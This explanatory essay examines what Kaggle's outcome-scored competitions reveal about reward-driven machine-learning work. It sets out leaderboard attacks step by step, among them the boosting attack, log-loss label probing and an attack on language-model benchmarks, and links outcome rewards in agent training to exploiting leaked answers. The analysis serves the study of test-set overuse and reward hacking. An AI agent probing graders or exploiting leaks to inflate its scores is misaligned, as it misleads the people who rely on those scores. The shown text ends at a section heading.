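# Kaggle competitions as evidence on what outcome-scored machine-learning work produces

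## How does a Kaggle competition reward machine-learning work?

Kaggle is a website that runs competitions in machine learning, the field in which computer programs learn to make predictions from examples. A company or research group posts data and a prediction problem, people submit predictions, and the entrants with the best scores win prize money and a place in the site's rankings. According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), a study written for a Kaggle hackathon, Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded the site, which launched in April 2010. Google acquired Kaggle in 2017. The site registered its millionth user that June and grew from 4.2 million users in March 2020 to 13.3 million in May 2023. Courses, forums and shared code have grown up around the competitions.

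For more than fifteen years, many people have done machine-learning work in Kaggle competitions for a reward that depended almost entirely on one measured number. AI developers now train software agents on similar rewards. The competitions are a long record of what people do, and what they leave undone, when they are rewarded this way.

### The data and the metric

In October 2022 a group of researchers opened a Kaggle competition on continuous gravitational waves, faint, long-lasting ripples in spacetime that physicists expect from spinning neutron stars. Entrants had to identify which data samples contained such a signal. According to the organisers' report, *Learning to detect continuous gravitational waves* (2025), the contest ran for three months and drew 936 teams, who made about 30,000 submissions.

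The host of a Kaggle competition makes most of the important decisions before anyone enters. According to Google's (2024) guide for hosts, the host uploads a solution file with the true answers and picks a metric, the formula that scores predictions against those answers. The host also sets the team size, the daily submission limit, the number of final entries and the deadline. Competitions usually last at least a couple of months, and Kaggle allows a year at most.

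Entrants receive a training set, in which each example comes with the right answer (called a label), and a test set without labels. In a toy contest from Google's guide, each row of data describes one crab, and the label is the crab's age. The entrant fits a model to the labelled crabs, runs it on the unlabelled ones and uploads a table listing each crab's identification number and predicted age. Kaggle's server compares that table with the solution file and returns a score.

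Four metrics come up again and again. Accuracy is the share of examples that the model puts in the right class. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is what guessing achieves and 1 is a perfect ordering. Log loss applies to predicted probabilities. If $y_i$ is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it did not, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave it, then

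$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

and lower is better. A prediction of 0.99 costs 0.01 if the event happened and 4.6 if it did not, which makes confident mistakes very expensive. For numerical answers such as a crab's age, many hosts use the root mean squared error:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i-y_i)^2}$$

$\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $y_i$ is the true value. Because the errors are squared, a ten-year error on one crab counts as much as one-year errors on a hundred crabs.

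The metric determines which improvements raise a competitor's score. Halving every predicted probability does not change AUC, because the order of the examples stays the same, but it can make the log loss much worse. The organisers of the gravitational-wave competition chose AUC as the most suitable metric Kaggle offered. Entrants therefore needed only to rank samples with a signal above samples without one, and had no reason to make their probabilities accurate.

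### Testing at home

A competitor who tries fifty models usually chooses among them by holding back part of the labelled data as a validation set, fitting each model on the rest (the training data), and comparing the models on the validation set. The chosen model is then judged on the test data.

Cross-validation uses every labelled example for both training and validation. The competitor divides the training set into, say, five parts, fits the model on four of them and scores it on the fifth. The competitor repeats this until each part has been the validation set once, then averages the five scores to estimate the model's score on the test set. This takes five rounds of training instead of one. The estimate also becomes less reliable the less the validation data resemble the test data. If the test set comes from a later period than the training set, a random division will mix past and future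 and make the model look better than it is.

Local testing has no daily limit. Paweł Jankiewicz, who holds Kaggle's highest rank for competitors, says in Banachewicz and Massaron's *The Kaggle Book* that in every contest he builds a framework that lets him run as many experiments as possible. In one early contest, he wrote each neural network layer as a short string of letters and numbers so that he could swap designs quickly.

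### Public scores and private scores

Kaggle divides the test set into a public part and a private part. In the usual arrangement, described in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), Kaggle shuffles the two parts together and releases them without labels, so entrants should not be able to tell which part an example belongs to. Entrants submit predictions for the whole test set. The server scores each submission on both parts but shows only the public score, which sets the entrant's place on the public leaderboard. The private score stays hidden until the deadline.

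Hosts differ in how they divide test data between the public and final scores. Forecasting contests usually divide it by date, according to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*. In the gravitational-wave contest, the public score used a small random fraction of the test set, and the final score used the whole set, including that fraction. The sizes also vary widely. Roelofs and colleagues list a contest on recognising objects in images with 300 public and 9,700 private examples, and another on voting outcomes with 696 of each. For a model that is right 90% of the time, chance alone can move the score by about three and a half percentage points on 300 examples, and by little more than half a point on 9,700.

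The daily submission limit restricts how much a competitor can learn from the public score. In a European Space Agency contest, entrants had to pick the genuine text out of each pair of texts. According to the contest's description, *Fake or Real* (2025), the public score uses 45% of the test texts and the private score uses the other 55%. Teams can make three submissions a day and choose up to two submissions in total for the final ranking. The organisers said they set these limits to guard against overfitting to the public texts.

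Other competitions also usually allow two final picks, which competitors make before they see any private score. Banachewicz and Massaron advise picking the submission with the best public score and the one that did best in the competitor's own cross-validation, in case the public score turns out to be a poor guide to the private score.

When the contest closes, Kaggle reveals the private leaderboard, and ranks sometimes change sharply, which competitors call a shake-up. The top ranks can also change before the close. In the gravitational-wave contest, a team called Space Coders dominated until about ten days before the end, when the order at the top changed. The private ranking becomes official only after Kaggle's staff have checked that entrants followed the rules, and disqualifications can still move people up.

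### Prizes, medals and points

Very few competitors win cash. In 2024 the AIMO Prize, a fund for AI systems that can solve problems from mathematical olympiads, divided $253,952 among the top five teams on the private leaderboard, provided they met a minimum performance requirement. Winners had to publish their code, data, methods and model parameters. Banachewicz and Massaron report that winners of ordinary commercial contests, which Kaggle calls Featured, license their work to the sponsor and write a detailed account of it.

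Medals reach further down the ranking. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, in *MLE-bench*, a test of AI agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions, set out the cutoffs:

| Medal | Up to 99 teams | 100–249 teams | 250–999 teams | 1,000 teams or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Top 10% | Top 10 | Top 10 plus 0.2% of teams | Top 10 plus 0.2% of teams |
| Silver | Top 20% | Top 20% | Top 50 | Top 5% |
| Bronze | Top 40% | Top 40% | Top 100 | Top 10% |

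In a competition with 936 teams, the team in 100th place earns a bronze medal and the team in 101st gets no medal, however small the gap between their scores. Medals count towards a competitor's title, which rises from Novice through Contributor, Expert and Master to Grandmaster.

Kaggle also keeps a general ranking by points. *Stranded Credentials* (2026), a study of Kaggle ranks as proof of skill, gives the formula for what each member of a team receives:

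$$\frac{100{,}000}{\sqrt{N_{\text{teammates}}}}\times \text{rank}^{-0.75}\times \log_{10}(1+\log_{10}N_{\text{teams}})\times e^{-t/500}$$

Here $t$ is the number of days since the deadline. In a field the size of the gravitational-wave contest, a lone winner would start with about 59,900 points, the runner-up with 35,600, the tenth with 10,650 and the hundredth with 1,900. A small gain in score near the top can therefore add many points. Because each member's points are divided by the square root of the team's size, four people who win together each receive half of what a lone winner would, or twice as much in total. Under this formula, points lose half their value in about 346 days and 48% remain after a year, though Banachewicz and Massaron write that very little does. Because of this decay, a competitor who wants to keep a high rank has to keep competing.

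### Outcome rewards, for people and for agents

Kaggle awards money, medals and points based on the private score. This is an outcome reward, meaning one computed only from a measured result and not from how the competitor reached it. In the usual format, competitors submit a table of predictions, so a model based on a sound idea about neutron stars earns the same as one based on an accident of the data if their predictions are equally good. The checks and the winners' reports cover method, but they come after the scoring and mostly concern the top-ranked competitors.

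Banachewicz and Massaron relay the statistician David Donoho's description of this arrangement as the Common Task Framework, which needs a public data set with a prediction task, competitors who share the task, and a system that scores their predictions. For such contests, Ustyuzhanin and Carlens (2024) specify a referee who reports scores objectively and automatically. Kaggle also hosts judged events, which fall outside the outcome-scored record. In its Analytics competitions, judges assess reports and charts, and in March 2026 Google opened judged hackathons to any host (*Now anyone can host a global AI challenge*).

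Reinforcement learning uses an outcome reward to change the worker. Take an AI agent, here a language model that can write and run code, and give it a Kaggle problem many times over. Each attempt $\tau$ is a long series of actions, such as reading files, writing code and fixing errors, and at the end a grader returns a single number $R(\tau)$. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's parameters $\theta$ to raise the reward it can expect. In a simple version, each attempt moves the parameters in the direction

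$$\left(R(\tau)-b\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$$

where $b$ is the average reward over attempts and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the agent takes that series of actions. Attempts that score above the average become more likely and attempts below it less likely. Since there is one number for the whole attempt, every action in a successful attempt gets the same push, whether it was careful modelling or the use of an answer that someone had left in the data by mistake.

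*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source language models, describes a pipeline that converts old Kaggle competitions into tasks for agents. One agent reads the competition's specification and writes the data-preparation code and the grading materials. A second agent inspects the public data, trains models and hands in a submission with a report. The pipeline then assigns each score to a tier, using thresholds that the developers worked out from the old leaderboards.

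### The size of the record

Kaggle publishes much of its history as a data set called Meta Kaggle. *Stranded Credentials* uses the snapshot of 29 July 2026, which holds 18,668,885 submissions by 9.3 million teams in 11,930 competitions. The site had 1,461 competitions when Roelofs and colleagues did their work in 2019. A companion archive, Meta Kaggle Code, contains about 5.9 million notebooks dating back to 2015. Notebooks are the documents in which Kaggle users write and run code.

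The totals overstate how much serious competition took place. They average about two submissions per team, compared with more than thirty in the gravitational-wave contest, so many entrants must have tried once or twice and left. Most of the competitions were also small. Of the roughly 10,000 that Kaggle had hosted by mid-2025, Bönisch and Losaria count 418 Featured or Research contests with prizes of at least 10,000 dollars. Even some of the busier contests were coursework. Roelofs and colleagues' list of accuracy contests with more than 1,000 submissions includes several homework assignments from the University of California, Berkeley. *Stranded Credentials* gives a better guide to serious competition, with a sample of 214 contests with deadlines from 2018 to 2025, in which 197,561 people took part a total of 444,698 times.

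Meta Kaggle includes scores but not the individual predictions behind them, which limits how closely outsiders can examine a result. Some hosts have released additional data. The hosts of the HiggsML challenge, a 2014 particle physics contest with 1,785 teams, later released its full data, including the true answers for the private test set.

### What kind of evidence this is

Kaggle competitions provide unusually good evidence on whether scores hold up. Nearly every submission has two scores, and its maker saw only one of them while working. Researchers can compare the two across thousands of submissions without collecting new data, on problems ranging from brain recordings to shopping.

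Kaggle competitions are weak evidence of what the reward caused, because no control group worked on the same problems for a different reward, such as payment for a clear explanation of the data. Competitors also choose whether to enter. Banachewicz and Massaron report a common complaint that Kaggle is full of inexperienced enthusiasts who will try anything for a score and a recruiter's attention. If that is even partly right, a habit of endless tuning may reflect who enters as much as what Kaggle rewards.

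Competitors have incentives besides the score. Most earn little or no money for many hours of work, and many of them compete to learn or to find a job. Some contests offer a job interview as the prize. Kaggle also awards medals for notebooks, data sets and forum posts, based on other users' votes. Any claim about how outcome rewards affect shared knowledge needs to account for these votes, because a competitor who publishes a useful notebook may be working for them. A reward computed from the private score alone would not provide that reason to share.

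Sharing also means that entries are not independent, so the number of teams that beat a baseline can overstate the number of separate discoveries. In another European Space Agency contest, on finding hidden triggers in forecasting models, 34% of teams beat the organisers' stronger baseline. The organisers' report, *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), attributes this largely to one public notebook that several teams reused. Only 14 teams improved on that notebook.

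Kaggle competitions leave out the work of defining the problem and choosing the metric. Jankiewicz told Banachewicz and Massaron that the host settles both before he arrives, whereas in his ordinary job nobody tells him how to do either. The record therefore covers only work on problems that already have a numerical measure of success. Kaggle has also changed its points, ranks and contest formats over the years, while machine-learning tools were changing too, so a difference between the contests of 2012 and those of 2022 could come from either change.

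## Does repeated scoring on the same test data inflate results?

A Kaggle competitor who makes three submissions a day for three months sees about 270 public scores, all from the same examples. Some models score well because they are good and others because they happen to suit those examples, so a competitor who keeps whatever scores highest will keep some of each. The inflation from choosing models this way is called adaptive overfitting. In theory, it can make a leaderboard meaningless within a few hundred submissions. Researchers who looked for it in Kaggle's records mostly found effects of a point or less, at least where the test set was large and the host had divided it at random.

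### Why scores should inflate

Consider someone who fixes $k$ models before seeing any scores and then tests all of them on $n$ examples. Each model has a true error rate, which it would show on unlimited fresh data, and a measured error rate on the $n$ examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that one model's measured rate is off by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Adding that up over all the models gives

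$$\Pr(\text{at least one of the } k \text{ rates is off by more than } \varepsilon)\le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting the right-hand side to a tolerable failure rate $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

which is of order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. Because $k$ appears only inside the logarithm, testing many models costs little. With 4,000 examples and a 5% failure rate, the margin is 2.1 points for one model, 3.6 points for a thousand and 4.7 points for a million.

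A competitor who looks at one score before building the next model breaks the assumption behind this bound, because the new model then depends on the test labels through that score. To repair the argument, one has to count every model the competitor might have submitted after every possible sequence of scores. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) do this count in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. An accuracy score on $n$ examples can take $n+1$ values, so over $k$ rounds the competitor might submit any of about $(n+1)^{k-1}$ models. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to $k$, so the error bound grows to roughly $\sqrt{k/n}$, ignoring a factor that depends on $\log n$. For 200 submissions on 4,000 examples, the bound is about 45 percentage points, which is too loose to rule out large inflation of the scores.

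### Climbing a leaderboard without a model

A loose bound does not prove that anything goes wrong. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that it can, with what they call a boosting attack. Suppose the labels are all yes or no, the metric is accuracy, and the test set has 12,000 examples, of which 4,000 count towards the public score. The attacker does the following:

1. Submit random labels for the whole test set, many times over.
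2. Keep the submissions that score above 50% and discard the rest.
3. For each example, take a majority vote among the kept submissions, and submit the result.

A random submission gets half the public labels right on average, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$, or 0.8 points when $n$ is 4,000. The ones that land above 50% exceed it by about $0.4/\sqrt n$ on average, so their mean accuracy is 50.6%. Each kept submission is therefore a very weak guide to the public labels. A majority vote makes a stronger guide out of many weak ones. With $m$ kept submissions, the number that are right about a given public label averages $m(\tfrac12+0.4/\sqrt n)$ and has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt m/2$. The majority is right when that number exceeds $m/2$, which happens with probability

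$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.4\,m/\sqrt n}{\sqrt m/2}\right)=\Phi\!\left(0.8\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With 200 kept submissions and 4,000 public labels, this gives a public accuracy of about 57%. On the 8,000 private examples the accuracy stays at 50%, because no score ever depended on those labels.

About half of all random submissions pass the cut, so the attack needs around 400 of them. At five a day that takes 80 days, roughly the length of an ordinary contest. The attacker does not need to know which examples are public. Rounding the scores does little to prevent the attack, which works as long as they are accurate to within about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.016 here. Blum and Hardt report that Kaggle rounded to five decimal places. The inflation grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$, the same rate as the pessimistic bound, so that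 bound is not just an artefact of the counting.

Some metrics reveal far more about the test labels per submission than accuracy does. Log loss adds up a separate penalty for each example, and a competitor can choose the submitted probabilities so that the total reveals several labels at once. This is a form of leaderboard probing, which means submitting predictions to learn hidden labels from the scores. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, tried it in the first stage of a Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening. Whitehill recovered all 512 test labels in fewer than 100 submissions and reached a perfect score and fourth place out of 848 without training a model.

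The final ranking used a larger test set, and Whitehill fell to 225th, still ahead of some 600 other entrants. The 512 known examples made up about a quarter of the larger set, which probably explains much of why Whitehill still ranked that high. Whitehill recommends that organisers compute final scores only on examples that the server has never scored before. In the gravitational-wave contest, the final score included the public fraction of the test set, contrary to this recommendation.

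### The Ladder

Both attacks need a precise score for every submission. Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard algorithm, the Ladder, that gives competitors less information. The host picks a step size $\eta$, say one percentage point, and the server compares each submission's error with the competitor's best published error so far. If the new error is lower by more than $\eta$, the server publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise the server repeats the old best, and the competitor learns only that the new model did not beat it by more than $\eta$.

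This restores the counting argument. An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times, so a competitor's whole history contains few updates, however many submissions there are. Listing when each update came and what the new value was takes about $(1/\eta+2)\log(4k/\eta)$ bits. Few histories means few models that the competitor could have been led to submit, and Hoeffding's inequality can cover them all. A smaller step allows more updates and so more ways to overfit, while a larger step makes the published scores coarser. The best compromise is a step of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, and the error of the leaderboard is then, with high probability, at most of order

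$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

Error here means the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the published best score and the true error of the best model submitted so far. The guaranteed limit on this error again depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm, and it holds whatever strategy competitors use.

The Ladder can keep a leaderboard accurate because it tracks only the best model. Giving every submission an accurate score is much harder. Under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can do so for many more than $n^2$ submissions on a test set of $n$ examples when each submission may depend on earlier scores.

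Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, even for models fixed in advance. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) narrowed the gap between this limit and their original guarantee with a randomised version whose error shrinks as $n^{-0.4}$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error takes eight times as much test data under the original guarantee, 5.7 times as much under Hardt's and four times as much at the theoretical limit.

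Blum and Hardt also gave a practical version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. In a simulation with 4,000 public labels, the boosting attack badly biased an ordinary leaderboard. The bias in the Ladder's scores was only as large as the luckiest random submission would produce, even after Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to do more damage to the Ladder. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's ranking was almost identical to Kaggle's, with a few swaps in the top ten. Using the Ladder would have made little difference to the contest because its competitors had hardly overfitted.

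Competitors can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), keeping the error within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $M/\varepsilon^3$ test examples, where $M$ is the number of accounts, so ten accounts need about ten times as much test data as one.

Reporting several scores for each model also weakens the protection that comes from changing what competitors see only when a submission beats the record. When users can weight many scores as they like, far more submissions are the best under some weighting. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that for a fixed number of criteria, the test data needed grows as $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of $\log k$, the data needed grows as $\sqrt k$, the same rate as when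 every submission is scored accurately.

Allouah and Duchi then attacked snapshots of four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. Their method resembles the boosting attack, but each submission was a random mixture of two existing language models instead of random labels. The attacker saw a submission's scores on the criteria only if no earlier submission matched or beat it on all of them. On average, the final mixture ranked first on the reused test data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials. When the attacker saw only the overall score, and only when it set a new record, this happened in 49% of trials. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. A Kaggle team making five submissions a day would need 18 years to reach 32,768. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary model development.

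### What happened in 120 competitions

Kaggle's records show how much repeated scoring inflates results without a deliberate attack. Roelofs and colleagues studied the 120 classification contests (in which models sort examples into categories) that had at least 1,000 submissions and used one of five common metrics. The public score minus the private score estimates the inflation, because the private score stands in for a score on fresh data.

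They looked most closely at the 34 contests that used accuracy. These are the four with the most submissions:

| Contest | Submissions | Public examples | Private examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can we predict voting outcomes? | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 |
| Allstate Purchase Prediction | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 |
| TensorFlow Speech Recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 |
| Cdiscount Image Classification | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 |

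The analysis had three levels, each stricter than the last. At the first, Roelofs and colleagues plotted every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. In 33 of the 34 contests, the points stayed close to the line where the two are equal. If competitors had been fitting their models to the public examples, public scores would have risen while private scores stalled. The exception was a contest on detecting surfaces for robots, whose organisers confirmed problems with how they had divided the test data.

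The second level covered only the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. Public and private scores still matched closely in the voting and Cdiscount contests. In the Allstate contest, the public score was about a point better than the private one. In the speech contest, the public score was about a point worse, the opposite of what overfitting would produce.

At the third level, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random division of the same test set would produce a gap as large as the one they saw. In the voting contest, the gaps were about what chance would produce. In the other three, large gaps were more common than chance would produce. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as would be expected if competitors were adapting to the public score.

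However, this test is very sensitive. It treats submissions as if each had its own random division of the data, but a chance quirk in the division affects similar models alike, so it can be counted hundreds of times. The test also detects tiny effects when the test set is large. In the Allstate contest, a one-point gap is about four standard errors for a single submission, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the gap is still small relative to an accuracy of about 55%.

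Roelofs and colleagues averaged the gap over all submissions to each contest. Most averages were within two points of zero, with about as many below zero as above. Of the five contests with larger gaps, one was the robot contest, and another had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The remaining three had a public set of 90 examples and private sets of 209 and 100. Almost all the large gaps came from classroom contests, which may get less checking than those with prize money. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples, public and private together, as a reasonable minimum.

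They treat the five contests as outliers, which is reasonable for two of them because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. But in theory, adaptive overfitting is greatest on small test sets, so leaving these contests out removes the cases most likely to show it. The finding is reassuring for someone with 50,000 test examples but of little use to someone with 200.

The evidence has other limits. For the 86 contests with metrics other than accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues had only total scores and could not calculate error bars, though the plots looked similar to those for accuracy. They did not study regression contests, in which competitors predict numbers such as prices and a few extreme errors can dominate the score. The two parts of a test set also usually come from the same source. If information about the answers has leaked into both, both scores rise and comparing them does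 not reveal the leak.

In a broader but rougher measurement across Kaggle's competitions, Bönisch and Losaria found that scores typically changed by 5–10% of the range of public scores when the private scores came out. This figure counts both rises and falls, and it includes competitions where the private data came from a later period. It therefore measures the overall instability of scores, only part of which can be due to overfitting.

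### Why the damage is usually small

One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that competitors are in effect following the Ladder algorithm if they use the public score only to check whether a new model is clearly better than their previous best. This fits Kaggle, where the leaderboard shows a single number for each model. Work by Allouah and Duchi suggests that it fits less well where developers study a whole table of results for each model.

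Competitors' models also resemble one another. Mania and colleagues compared 66 models on ImageNet, a widely used test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. For each pair, they measured how often both models were right or both were wrong on the same image. This happened 85% of the time, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made their mistakes independently.

Such similarity between models limits overfitting. If a test set happens to contain few of the images that one model misclassifies, it probably also contains few that a similar model misclassifies, so testing the second model adds little chance of a misleadingly good score. Mania and colleagues calculate that, with 50,000 test images, the standard bound lets someone test about 257,000 models fixed in advance and still be 95% sure that every score is within one percentage point of its true value. Taking similarity into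 account raises that number of models about fourfold.

When Blum and Hardt randomly split the private data from the photo-quality contest in different ways, the scores of the top 50 submissions also tended to rise or fall together. Kaggle's public notebooks probably make submissions more alike, since many teams start from the same code. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used AI agents to test the related explanation that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words.

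Competitions have no control group that worked without a leaderboard. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, created one in an experiment with 36,000 models. In each run they trained 30 models with randomly chosen hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the step size for each update. They then picked a winner twice, once by its score on separate validation data and once by its score on the test data. The difference between the two winners' test scores is the inflation from choosing on the test set.

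On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the inflation averaged between 0.1 and 0.2 points, depending on the type of model. On MRPC, a much smaller data set about whether two sentences mean the same thing, it was between 1.0 and 1.6 points. The inflation was exactly zero in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, nearly always because both methods had picked the same model. It was zero in only 13% of the MRPC runs. Choosing on the test set barely changed the ranking of model types. Across five data sets with eight model types each, two neighbouring pairs swapped places, and the differences within those pairs were well within the noise.

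Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should be free to tune on test data if they say so openly. Their experiment only partly supports this. The rankings held because every model got the same treatment, and someone who tunes on the test set while rivals do not will still gain an advantage. Their search was also mild because it drew 30 settings at random, whereas a competitor with a public leaderboard can use each score to choose the next setting. They add that inflation may build up when many groups reuse the same test set for years, and that it may be worse for regression.

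### Why ranks still move

The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites the Kaggle study by Roelofs and colleagues as evidence that public scores predict the order of teams on private data remarkably well. This claim goes further than the study, which analysed scores rather than ranks because ranks can change a lot even when scores barely change.

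Take two equally good models and suppose that on 4% of examples one is right and the other is wrong. On a test set of 1,000 that makes 40 examples, and each is as likely to favour one model as the other. One model's lead over the other then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40}$, about 6.3 examples, or 0.6 points. In general, if two models disagree in this way on a share $d$ of $n$ examples, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about

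$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

A model that is truly better by 0.3 points would still score lower than its rival about three times in ten. When fifty teams in a contest are within half a point of each other, their order is largely luck and will change on a new set of examples.

The same arithmetic explains why leaders tend to fall. If luck alone makes the scores of 100 equally good teams vary this much, the team on top of the public leaderboard will be about 1.1 points above the average. It can expect to lose that whole lead on the private data, even if nobody tuned to the public score. For the photo-quality contest, Blum and Hardt compared the top submission on the public leaderboard with each of the next nine, using the 8,400 private examples. After correcting for the number of comparisons, only the submissions ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first.

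Ranks can move far on a small test set, as they did in WattBot 2025, a Kaggle contest on answering questions from documents. The contest used 66% of its 282 test questions for the public score and 34% for the private one. According to *KohakuRAG* (2026), the winning team's report, the teams in 21st and 20th place on the public leaderboard finished second and third, while the teams in second and third on the public leaderboard fell to fourth and ninth. The report suggests that the rising teams' methods generalised better.

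Chance is enough to explain these changes. The private part had about 96 questions. If the contest's score behaves roughly like accuracy, a team that is right 85% of the time should expect its score to change by about 4.5 points between the two parts. The two teams that rose gained 5.5 and 4.4 points, and the two that fell lost 4.6 and 3.7. The winning team lost 4.1 points and kept first place by 0.3 points, less than the value of one answer out of 96.

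In the TrackML challenge, by contrast, the leader on the public leaderboard did fit an entry to the public score. *Towards impactful challenges* (2023) reports that this competitor's program automatically resubmitted the entry five times a day, the maximum, with slightly different parameters each time, and eventually one version got a lucky score. The competitor finished first on the public leaderboard and seventh on the private one. This method is the selection step of the boosting attack without the majority vote, and scoring on a hidden test set was enough to undo its advantage.

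The M5 Forecasting contest had a much larger shake-up. Competitors predicted daily sales at Walmart over 28 days, and the private score covered a later period than the public one. Bönisch and Losaria report that many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by a factor such as 1.02 or 1.05. This raised their public scores, and it seemed sensible because sales had risen every June in earlier years, but sales did not rise in June 2016. Some of the top 100 teams dropped far down the ranking, and teams that had not adjusted their forecasts rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. A random split of the test data would have hidden the mistake, because the multiplier would have helped on both parts.

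A 2025 contest for AI agents also produced a large gap in its planning track, where the average private score was 11.3 points below the average public score of 54, according to *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026). In the other track the drop was only 1.4 points, but one team moved nine places. The analysis attributes part of the discrepancy between public and private results to the two evaluations rewarding different behaviour. The 11.3-point gap is therefore a poor measure of adaptive overfitting, but it does show that newer kinds of contest may not have the small gaps found in large Kaggle contests.

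### When the winner's lead is smaller than the noise

Noise matters most where test data are expensive, as they are in medicine. In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) examined eight Kaggle contests on medical images, five on diagnosing disease and three on segmentation, which means outlining an organ or an abnormality. For each contest, they measured how much the difference between public and private scores varied across submissions, which they called the evaluation noise, and compared it with the winner's lead over an entry at the edge of the top 10%.

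In five of the eight contests, including those on lung cancer, schizophrenia, prostate cancer and bleeding in the brain, the noise was larger than the winner's lead. In a sixth, on marking collapsed lungs, private scores were lower than public ones by more than the winner's lead, which Varoquaux and Cheplygina read as overfitting. Only the contests on COVID-19 and marking nerves had a winner ahead by more than the noise. The comparison is a little harsh because this measure of noise includes luck in the public score, while the final ranking depends only on the private one. Even so, a hospital choosing between the winner and the entry at the edge of the top 10% would often have little reason to prefer the winner.

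Bönisch and Losaria describe an extreme case from 2021, a contest to predict a genetic feature of brain tumours from scans. Only about 310 samples were available, and the contest produced a ranking even though the scores were nearly indistinguishable from those of random guesses.

Published research has the same problem, without a private leaderboard to expose it. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a leading conference on medical image computing. More than 80% of them claimed that a new method beat earlier ones. In the classification papers, the typical improvement was one point of accuracy and the typical test set had 500 images. Because papers rarely report how often two models are right on the same images, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated this from other data. They then calculated the probability that the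 new method was not really better than the runner-up. This probability was above 5% for 86% of the classification papers and above 30% for 58% of them. They estimate that a test set would need at least 4,000 images to establish a one-point improvement.

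## How have competitors gained from leaked information?

Competitors can also raise their scores with leaked information, meaning information about the answers that is in the competition data but would not be available when someone uses the model. Using it usually leaves no gap between public and private scores. Competitors have won prizes this way, sometimes with the host's consent and at least once by fraud.

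### What counts as leakage

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the thing to be predicted) that should not legitimately be available. Whether information is legitimate depends on the model's purpose. For example, a record of antibiotics given for pneumonia is a legitimate input for a program that checks hospital bills, but not for one that predicts which incoming patients will catch pneumonia.

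Leaks can enter through features (the columns of input data) or examples (the rows). A leaking feature reveals the answer. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) gives the trivial case of a model that predicts sickness from the number of sick days taken. A leaking example is a training row that reveals something about a test row, such as a labelled copy of it.

Leaked information can come from after the date a prediction is meant to be made. Rosset and Perlich's team at IBM once predicted which companies would buy IBM products, using purchases up to the end of 2006 and the text of the companies' websites. The team had only the current websites, and some of these mentioned the IBM product WebSphere because the company had since bought it. The team deleted the obvious words but could not rule out subtler traces of later purchases.

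When a model predicts a future outcome, every input must have the value it had at the time of the prediction. Kaufman and colleagues recommend marking which data was legitimately available for each prediction and building the model from that data alone, which they call learn-predict separation. Kaggle competitors can rarely do this because the host has already prepared the data and often removed the dates.

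### Why a private test set misses leaks

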